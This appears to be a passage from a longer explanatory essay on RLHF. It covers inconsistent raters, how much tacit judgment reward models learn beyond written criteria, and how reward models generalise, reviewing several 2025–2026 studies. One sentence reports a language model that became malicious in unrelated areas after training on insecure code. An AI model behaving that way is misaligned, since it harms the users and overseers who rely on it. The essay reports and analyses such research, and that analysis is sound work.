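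A nurse rating medical advice under a short time limit can't recognize a dangerous dose in a paragraph she hasn't reached, or tell at a glance whether a link works. The limit does little harm when an expert is judging something visible at once, but much more when she has to check a fact or follow a long argument. Raters outside their own field have less relevant knowledge even when they read everything. The same nurse judging advice about a boiler might judge it by its confident tone because she has never learned what a bad repair sounds like.

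### Choices with no settled preference

Some raters may have no preference to report, however much time they get. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave practically random answers when researchers asked them the same political question months apart, apparently answering just to be cooperative. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that RLHF data contains similar responses, and that developers should look for them before deciding how to combine people's views.

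They looked for evidence in PRISM, in which people score answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a rater scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart, and sorted these cases into four categories.

| Category | What lies behind the response | Example of one rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference at all | 10, 50 and 100 for a routine reply to "Hello" | 25 |
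| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or carelessness | 47 and 1 for a reply that merely repeated the user's message | 4 |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, though possibly an unsettled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 1 |

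These numbers describe only the cases in which people contradicted themselves, so they don't mean that 57 per cent of all ratings are empty. The frequency of contradictions is also uncertain. The main analysis found them in 20 per cent of 683 pairs of very similar items, while a robustness check with the same similarity threshold and a far larger pool found them in 55 per cent.

In the second dataset, *PluriHarms* (2026), people in the United States rated how harmful prompts were. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a rater's two scores for a pair differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise a reactor's power by manipulating boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

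The paper presents this as a preference that changed with the wording, but the rater may not have known enough about reactors to see that the requests were alike. Differences of more than 30 points occurred in 24 per cent of cases for the reactor prompts and 22 per cent for a pair about finding weaknesses in software, but in only 5 per cent for two questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. If the problem is missing knowledge, a developer should hire people who understand reactors rather than discard the responses as preferences that never existed.

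Neither dataset tests preference comparisons, because people scored single answers in PRISM and prompts without answers in *PluriHarms*. Someone whose idea of "70 out of 100" drifts during the day may still rank two replies consistently, just as the pupils who couldn't agree on marks could agree on which work was better. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a comparison can be a more direct task and that many RLHF judgments probably reflect stable preferences. They worry more about questions of value, where raters have to weigh considerations they may never have thought about.

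### What removing inconsistent raters does

When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the more inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful reversed for 18.6 per cent of prompts. The consistent raters also gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency pushes the combined verdict toward leniency, rather than just adding harmless noise.

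This depends on how they measured inconsistency. They grouped different prompts by theme, such as self-harm, and measured how much a person's scores varied within each theme. They didn't ask people to rate the same prompt again. They then divided that variation by the amount expected in random groups of the same size drawn from that person's ratings. A ratio near 1 is supposed to suggest that the person has no structured view of the theme.

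Suppose two people rate six prompts about self-harm. One gives scores of 85, 85, 90, 90, 95 and 95. The other gives 5, 10 and 15 to questions from worried parents and 85, 90 and 95 to requests for methods. The variances are about 17 and 1,617. If random groups of each person's ratings had an average variance of 1,200, dividing by that average would give ratios of 0.01 for the first person and 1.35 for the second. By this measure, the second person is less consistent than chance because she distinguished parents from people who may be in danger. Removing raters like her would make the verdicts harsher and less sensitive to such differences.

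The details of the simulation are another reason for caution. For each prompt, the researchers repeatedly drew five raters from the full pool, the more consistent half or the less consistent half, and took the majority's verdict. Compared with the full pool, the label changed for 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and for 11 when only the less consistent half did. The filter removed half of the raters, not just a few unreliable ones, and keeping the less consistent half instead also changed labels. Some verdicts would change just from drawing a different five raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model.

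### Telling a tacit preference from an absent one

The nurse can't fully explain why she prefers answer B, and a rater without a preference can't explain a random choice either. Asking for reasons may not distinguish the two, because people can invent plausible reasons for either kind of choice. Ghafouri and colleagues classified the scores for the reply to "Hello" as non-attitudes partly because they couldn't imagine what preference would produce them. That is convincing for a greeting that one person scored 10, 50 and 100, but the same reasoning could lead researchers to dismiss the judgment of an expert whose reasons nobody has yet put into words.

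In another of their examples, one prompt asks which household items people misuse for self-injury and says the writer wants to avoid the risks. A second prompt asks about common objects that people might use, and why they are risky. The researchers expected raters to find the first less harmful because it states a safe purpose. One rater scored the first 45 and the second 0, and the researchers treated this as a sign of a non-attitude. But a crisis counselor might give the same scores because the stated purpose sounds like a cover story. We can't tell from the two numbers whether this rater had that suspicion or wasn't paying attention.

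Saravanan and colleagues propose a better test, which is to repeat the question. Someone who judges 20 pairs twice, choosing at random, has about a 2 per cent chance of making the same choice both times on 15 or more, so a rater who is that consistent is probably responding to something in the replies. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 15 to 20 items per person, with at least 20 other items in between so that people don't simply remember their answers. In their example, repeating 5 per cent of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. Developers can also swap the order of the replies or reword the instructions.

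A rater who always chooses the longer reply will pass all these tests. So will three raters if one consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting and the third practical. Ghafouri and colleagues therefore call consistency necessary but not sufficient. For a single pair, it may not even be necessary. The nurse could imagine a dying man on Monday and a man with an infection on Thursday, and make opposite choices without any change in what she values. She could also waver between two replies that are on a par.

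Ghafouri and colleagues suggest reducing such problems with concrete rubrics and separate ratings for each aspect of an answer. This would probably make the nurse more consistent, but it would also bring back the first half of the dilemma, because she would be scoring qualities someone else had listed.

A developer could instead test what changes her choices. If someone adds a paragraph of padding to the reply she rejected, she should still reject it. If someone changes one line of her preferred reply so that it would frighten a family, she should notice and switch, even if she can't say what is wrong. Other hospice nurses who haven't seen her choices should agree with her more often than people without nursing experience do, much as the mathematicians' comparisons differed from those of non-mathematicians. Passing these tests would be good evidence that her preference exists and comes from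 her work. But she could also pass them because of a habit that all hospice nurses share, so the developer would still need to find out how families fared after reading the replies she preferred.

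## How much unstated judgment a trained model picks up

Suppose the nurse passes those tests and her choices reflect a skill she can't fully explain. A reward model trained on her choices might learn that skill, or only the parts a careful interviewer could have written down. The articulability gap is a way to tell which, because it compares a model that learns directly from the judgments with one limited to written criteria and programmed checks.

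Spangher and colleagues measured this gap on 2.8 million texts from seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humor. The texts come with 317 million human judgments. About 16 million are individual decisions, reviews or votes, and the rest are totals such as counts of likes. These are found judgments, which people had already made in the course of work or life, whereas the nurse's comparisons are elicited. They include gatekeepers' verdicts (such as a conference accepting a paper), experts' selections (such as a prize), and crowds' votes and citations. The researchers could calculate a gap for 28 of the collection's 42 prediction tasks.

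### Three predictors of the same judgments

The simplest predictor uses only programs, which can check whether a change to some software breaks an existing test, or count the paragraphs in a story. The second adds criteria written in words, such as whether a story's rhythm holds when someone reads it aloud. An AI judge scores each text on each criterion, and a statistical model learns from the human judgments how much weight to give each score. The scores are the only information this predictor has about a text. The third, which Spangher and colleagues call the full model, takes the text itself as input. It is a fairly small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and they trained it on the judgments much as a developer trains a reward model on comparisons.

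They compare the predictors by AUC, short for "area under the curve". This is the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text that people favored than to a randomly chosen one that they didn't. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect prediction earns 1, so only the part above 0.5 counts as success:

articulable share = (AUC with written criteria − 0.5) / (AUC of the full model − 0.5)

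A gap means little if the researchers missed obvious criteria. They used four automated methods to find criteria, such as showing a language model texts that the predictor had got wrong and asking it for new ones. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guides and community rules. To estimate what the search had missed, they adapted a method that ecologists use to count species. If a round of searching adds G to the AUC, and a fraction μ of its proposals are new, the criteria still missing would add at most about G × μ / (1 − μ). For example, if a round added 0.004 and 40 per cent of its proposals were new, the missing criteria would add at most about 0.003.

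The estimate assumes that a search finds the most valuable criteria first, and it isn't small for every task. For predicting which press releases news outlets would pick up, the missing criteria could have been worth 0.13, about five times the gap the researchers measured.

The full model can also do well by responding to spurious cues, which predict a judgment but have nothing to do with quality. To find these cues, the researchers scrambled the words of each text and checked which criteria still worked. If a measure of a story's pacing still works after scrambling, it is measuring vocabulary or length instead. They also compared texts that shared a suspected cue, and had a language model judge doubtful cases. To test this procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55 per cent of popular jokes and 15 per cent of unpopular ones, and the procedure identified the criteria that responded to the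 mark.

### Upvotes for short stories

On the Reddit forum r/WritingPrompts, people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. Written criteria and programmed checks predicted which stories did well with an AUC of 0.665, and the full model reached 0.792. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, the articulable share is 0.165 / 0.292, or about 57 per cent. Increasing the number of criteria from 8 to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, close to the estimated limit of 0.668, so adding criteria had almost stopped helping.

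Spangher and colleagues use this 57 per cent in their main results, but the 0.792 behind it still includes the effect of spurious cues. They identified 70 such cues for this task, including short, fragmentary paragraphs and the number of quotation marks. Removing their influence from the full model's scores left an AUC of 0.737, which raises the articulable share to 0.165 / 0.237, or 70 per cent, and reduces the unstated part from 43 to 30 per cent. This correction may go too far, because a longer story can also be a better one, and removing the effect of length then removes some of the effect of real quality.

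Stories are one of the stronger cases. Of the 13 tasks given this correction, the full model stayed ahead of the written criteria in only three, and in one of those by just 0.005. The researchers regard the other ten as uninformative because the correction is so severe. That is a fair reading, but only two tasks show a clear gap under the strictest analysis.

Posting time and order alone predicted the votes better (0.829) than reading the stories did. Readers see early stories more often, and keen writers may also post early. When the researchers compared only stories from similar points in a thread, the gap shrank by about 30 per cent.

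In another experiment, a language model described each story in 60 words without seeing the votes, and the researchers trained a predictor on the descriptions alone. With 76,867 stories, the predictor scored 0.771, against 0.802 for a model trained on the full texts, so the descriptions kept 77 per cent of the full-text model's advantage over the written criteria. In a smaller test, plain plot summaries with no evaluative language did about as well as the original descriptions. Most of what the criteria missed was therefore easy to put into words one story at a time, but the search hadn't produced a general statement of which stories readers like. Polanyi's account of clues would predict this pattern.

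### Which judgments are hardest to write down

The table shows results from several fields, before the correction for spurious cues.

| Judgment | Who judged | Programmed checks | With written criteria | Full model | Articulable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upvotes for stories | Crowd | 0.609 | 0.665 | 0.792 | 57% |
| Citations of research papers | Crowd | 0.695 | 0.724 | 0.888 | 58% |
| Code changes accepted on GitHub | Gatekeeper | 0.550 | 0.638 | 0.692 | 72% |
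| Upvotes for jokes | Crowd | 0.634 | 0.721 | 0.760 | 85% |
| Public comments that an agency answered | Gatekeeper | 0.711 | 0.791 | 0.832 | 88% |
| Accepted answers to mathematics questions | Gatekeeper | 0.591 | 0.632 | 0.644 | 92% |
| Articles placed on news homepages | Experts | 0.643 | 0.729 | 0.740 | 95% |

In software, mathematics, law and journalism, written criteria typically account for at least 85 per cent of what the full model can predict. The gap between the written criteria and the full model is largest in fiction and academic peer review.

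The result for jokes surprised Spangher and colleagues, who had expected humor to be among the hardest fields to put into words. But one of the strongest criteria for jokes was how likely people were to share them, which nearly restates the question. An AI judge that scores a joke on this criterion has to use its own sense of what people find funny. As with Microsoft AI's style guide, some of the 85 per cent probably still depends on unstated judgment, supplied by the judge instead of the voters.

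Experts' selections had a median gap of 0.022 in AUC, about half that of gatekeepers' verdicts (0.044) and crowd votes (0.047). The researchers suggest that editors and juries have to defend their choices, which favors reasons they can state. Gaps also tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment (a correlation of 0.46 across the 28 tasks), which the researchers read as a sign of collective tacit knowledge. But they acknowledge that this correlation largely reflects the differences between the three kinds of judgment, and most of the variation between tasks remains unexplained. The timing of the stories shows that crowds also respond to what they happen to see.

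Some apparent gaps come from combining groups with different standards. In one task, the predictors had to identify posts that moderators had removed from four Reddit communities devoted to books, television and horror fiction. With a single set of weights for all four, the written criteria reached 0.606 and the full model 0.889, an articulable share of 27 per cent. When the researchers set the weights separately for each community, the same criteria reached between 0.696 and 0.837. Much of the apparently tacit knowledge was disagreement between communities about which criteria mattered. Separate weights did not narrow the gap in eight other tasks, so this explanation does not apply generally. But a developer who pooled comparisons from hospice and emergency nurses could easily mistake a difference between their standards for tacit knowledge, even though each group could state its own standard.

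### What the criteria missed

Two people read texts that the full model had judged accurately but the written criteria had judged poorly. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a new idea. These qualities are easy to name but hard to turn into a criterion, and novelty is especially hard because it depends on what else exists. The AI judge marked 99 per cent of jokes as using a move that regular readers would find too easy or overused. It read one joke at a time, with no others for comparison.

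To predict citations, Spangher and colleagues gave the criteria-based predictor a rough record of how similar papers had fared. This closed 46 per cent of the gap without adding any criterion, but the same method did not help with jokes. The nurse remembers similar cases too. She may wince at a phrase because she has heard it too often at bedsides, while a judge scoring a single reply against a rubric would see nothing wrong with it.

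The researchers ruled out other explanations for the gap one at a time, but they say this doesn't prove that what remains is tacit knowledge as a person holds it. No expert wrote a rubric for the study, so a group of hospice nurses who worked on one for a month might do better than an automated search. A more capable AI judge might also score higher with the same criteria. The researchers estimate that a perfect judge would add at most 0.031 to the AUC, but they extrapolated this from open models much weaker than the best ones available in 2026.

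### Choosing by written criteria

Even a modest gap can matter when someone uses a predictor to choose the best option. For each story prompt, Spangher and colleagues checked whether each predictor's top choice was a story that readers had liked. In 170 cases, only one of the two predictors chose such a story, and in 101 of those it was the full model. The full model also did better in 13 of the 16 tasks where they could make this comparison.

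The researchers' other finding about selection, that emphasizing written criteria loses unstated preferences but not the reverse, is less well supported. They collected texts written by several language models, added real human ones, and had both the full model and the criteria-based predictor rank them. On average, the full model's favorite came at the 71st percentile of the criteria-based predictor's ranking, and the criteria-based predictor's favorite came at the 69th percentile of the full model's. The paper's main text gives these figures as 0.7 and 0.6, which makes the difference look much larger. For answers to mathematics questions, the difference was slightly reversed. Nobody judged the selected texts, and the researchers did not train a language model to satisfy either predictor. Training on rubrics may well weaken preferences that the rubrics leave out, but the 101 stories are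 better evidence for this than the rankings are.

### From found judgments to raters' comparisons

None of these judgments is about an AI assistant's reply to a frightened family. Found judgments can also favor a reply because someone posted it first. The nurse's comparisons avoid this because she sees both replies side by side.

Spangher and colleagues nevertheless argue against going back to preference comparisons. They consider comparisons an artificial picture of how people judge in practice, and harder to collect at scale. They also argue that people under observation tend to give preferences they can already put into words. If so, this undermines the main reason for asking the nurse to choose.

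For this last claim they cite a 1977 paper by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. But that paper is about the reasons people give for what they do, which are often wrong, and people who explain their choices badly can still choose well, as the chick sexers did. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) provides some more direct evidence. In that study, some people learned an explicit rule for comparing two stretches of behavior, such as by the total reward each one earned. Their choices then fitted the rule better than an untrained group's did. So instructions can pull comparisons toward a stated standard. Old habits can too, as they did for the examiners who added up marks when asked to compare scripts. Neither result shows that raters do this when left to themselves.

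Movva and colleagues extracted recognizable features from raters' comparisons, but these achieved only about two thirds of the reward model's gain over chance. If comparisons contained only what people can articulate, the features should have come closer, so the result counts against that claim. The figure lies between those for stories and for accepted code changes, but the two methods are too different for a close comparison. Movva and colleagues made no comparable search for missing features and didn't correct the reward model for spurious cues other than length.

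### Putting a model's inferences into words

Researchers can try to put into words what a model has learned from choices, as GPT-4o did with the tutors' replies. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) does this for preference models. It starts from a weakness of the usual Bradley–Terry approach, which treats every difference between two options as an equally plausible reason for a choice. A student who picks Brown over Penn State probably wants small classes and doesn't care that Brown comes first in the alphabet, but the record of the choice doesn't include the reason.

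In their method, a language model first writes reasons someone might have for choosing each option in many pairs, then condenses them into 10 or 15 dimensions, such as emotional depth for movies or privacy for moral dilemmas. The researchers then find the direction in an embedding that corresponds to each dimension and restrict the preference model to those directions instead of all 4,096 numbers.

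The researchers tested this with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose between movies. Each person made 20 choices, and the researchers predicted each choice from the other 19. Using the named dimensions made these predictions more accurate than using the same number of random directions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for movies. Some participants also saw the model's inferences in words after each choice and could correct them. Removing the inferences they disagreed with made predictions a further 4.5 points more accurate for dilemmas but 0.7 points less accurate for movies, a drop that could easily be chance. Adjusting the strength of each inference improved predictions by 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 points for movies.

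In every condition, participants preferred the summaries based on their corrections, even in the one where the corrections had not improved the predictions. Similarly, a nurse might agree with a rubric inferred from her choices but keep using other criteria to choose.

This study can't measure an articulability gap, because it never compares the named dimensions with an unrestricted model. Random directions are also a weak baseline. Ten directions chosen only to capture as much variation as possible predicted movie choices about as well as the named ones. Wojtowicz and colleagues also applied the method to AI answers, the one domain that resembles preference data for a chat assistant, but didn't test it on people's choices there. The method fitted worst in this domain, where 15 dimensions such as conciseness and clarity captured only 6 per cent of the variation between options, compared with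 15 to 17 per cent for dilemmas, movies and wines. Much of that variation may not matter to anyone, so people might still be able to state far more than 6 per cent of what they want from an answer.

### What pretraining already supplies

Language models could write plausible reasons for strangers' choices because their training text is full of people explaining what they like. A reward model may likewise get most of its skill at judging from pretraining, the initial training to predict the next word, while the raters' labels only select which of its existing concepts to use. If so, the model already had a concept of kindness before it was trained on the nurse's comparisons, and they only trained it to apply that concept in cases like these.

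Spangher and colleagues ran a relevant test, although they designed it for another purpose. They asked the AI judge whether each text would succeed, without giving it any criteria or training it on the outcomes. For citations it reached an AUC of 0.835, which is 87 per cent of the full model's improvement over guessing. The figure was 91 per cent for jokes but only 37 per cent for stories, so the full model must have learned a good deal from the story votes that the judge lacked or didn't use. The judge may also have memorized some famous papers and popular jokes from its training text, which would make the first two results less impressive.

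If labels only select a concept, a few thousand should be nearly enough for training. On the stories, a model trained on the full texts scored about 0.71 with 6,000 examples, 0.79 with 24,000 and 0.80 with 76,867. That looks more like learning a particular readership's taste, though a model with many relevant concepts might also need thousands of examples to learn how to weigh them.

The evidence that pretraining affects a reward model's values is firmer. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two families of language model, Llama and Gemma. The researchers used each reward model to score every word or word fragment in its vocabulary as a response to a prompt, then examined the highest and lowest scorers. The two families showed systematically different values, and the differences were already visible in the underlying language models.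 They also persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models, controlling for the source and amount of preference data. Two developers could therefore buy the same comparisons from the same nurses, use them to train different language models, and end up with reward models that differ on matters the nurses never judged.

Narrow training can also have broad effects. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite a language model that behaved maliciously in areas unrelated to programming after other researchers trained it to write insecure code. They see this as an inference no sensible person would draw from the data. The result also fits the idea that training selects concepts, since a few examples of bad code may have selected a concept as broad as malice.

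### How reward models do in new situations

The two accounts differ on how a reward model would handle the user whose mother has taken twice her dose of morphine. If labels teach the skill, the model should get worse as cases become less like the ones the nurse judged, and the remedy is to collect comparisons about emergencies. If labels select a concept, the result depends on which one. "What an experienced nurse would send" and "opens with sympathy" might favor the same reply in nearly all the nurse's pairs. The model could handle the overdose without having seen one if the labels selected the first concept, but it would get the case wrong if they selected the second. More pairs in which both concepts favor the same reply wouldn't help. The developer would need pairs in which the reply that opens with sympathy is the more dangerous one.

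The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) concludes that existing reward models generalize poorly, especially those that output only a score. In one experiment it reviews, a reward model was right 72.3 per cent of the time on familiar kinds of prompts and answers. Accuracy fell to 65.7 per cent when researchers replaced some of the words in the answers with random ones, and to 70.3 per cent when they translated the prompts into other languages. The second drop is small, so most of what the model had learned carried over to the other languages, as the pretraining account would predict for a model already trained on text in several of them.

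A newer test separates what a model could do before it was trained as a judge from what that training added. *RM-OPD* (2026) trained reward models in three specialist areas and then tested them on ordinary chat. The starting model chose the better answer 59.4 per cent of the time. The paper's own method raised this to 61.0 per cent, while training on a mixture of the three areas lowered it to 58.1 per cent, so nearly all of the ability on this test was there from the start. On pairs of creative texts, the mixture did better than the paper's method, at 67.7 per cent against 65.0 per cent, so success in one unfamiliar area is a poor guide to success in another.

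Training on written criteria can also transfer to new situations. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026), researchers trained a language model on medical tasks with rewards built from written criteria. Its score rose from 0.189 to 0.255 on a difficult test of finance and law, and from 0.345 to 0.425 on one that includes chemistry and consulting. Better performance in new situations is therefore not in itself a reason to prefer comparisons to written criteria. But these tests also grade answers by written criteria, so they would not have detected the loss of anything those criteria leave out.

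Some failures in new situations come from missing facts, and better judgment wouldn't prevent them. *OpenReward* (2025) describes a reward model that looks up outside evidence before it judges. Trained on only 27,000 examples, it beat other reward models on kinds of tests that weren't in its training. A model like this could check a morphine dose regardless of what it had learned from the nurse about tone.

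Trained models seem to handle new people better than new subjects. On a mathematics website where users offer a bounty for the best answer, Spangher and colleagues found almost the same gap for users whose earlier decisions were in the full model's training data (0.029) as for users who were not in that data (0.032). The model had therefore learned a standard that users share, as in OpenAI's test on new groups of raters.

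Such a standard lasts longer in some fields than in others. The researchers retrained the full model on earlier years only and tested it on later ones. For conference papers and the BBC's most-read articles, it did almost as well as a model trained on all years. For press releases, a model trained on data up to 2021 lost 0.066 in AUC on releases from 2022 and 2023 and did worse than the written criteria, although a smaller training set may explain part of this. For jokes, training only on the years up to 2018 reduced the model's lead over the written criteria on jokes from 2019 and 2020 from 0.060 to 0.007, so nearly everything it had learned from the votes beyond those criteria was out of date within two years. The performance of the written criteria hardly dropped in either case, though the search that produced them had used all the years. If the norms of hospice care change as quickly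 as tastes in jokes, a reward model's advantage over a good rubric may be as short-lived.
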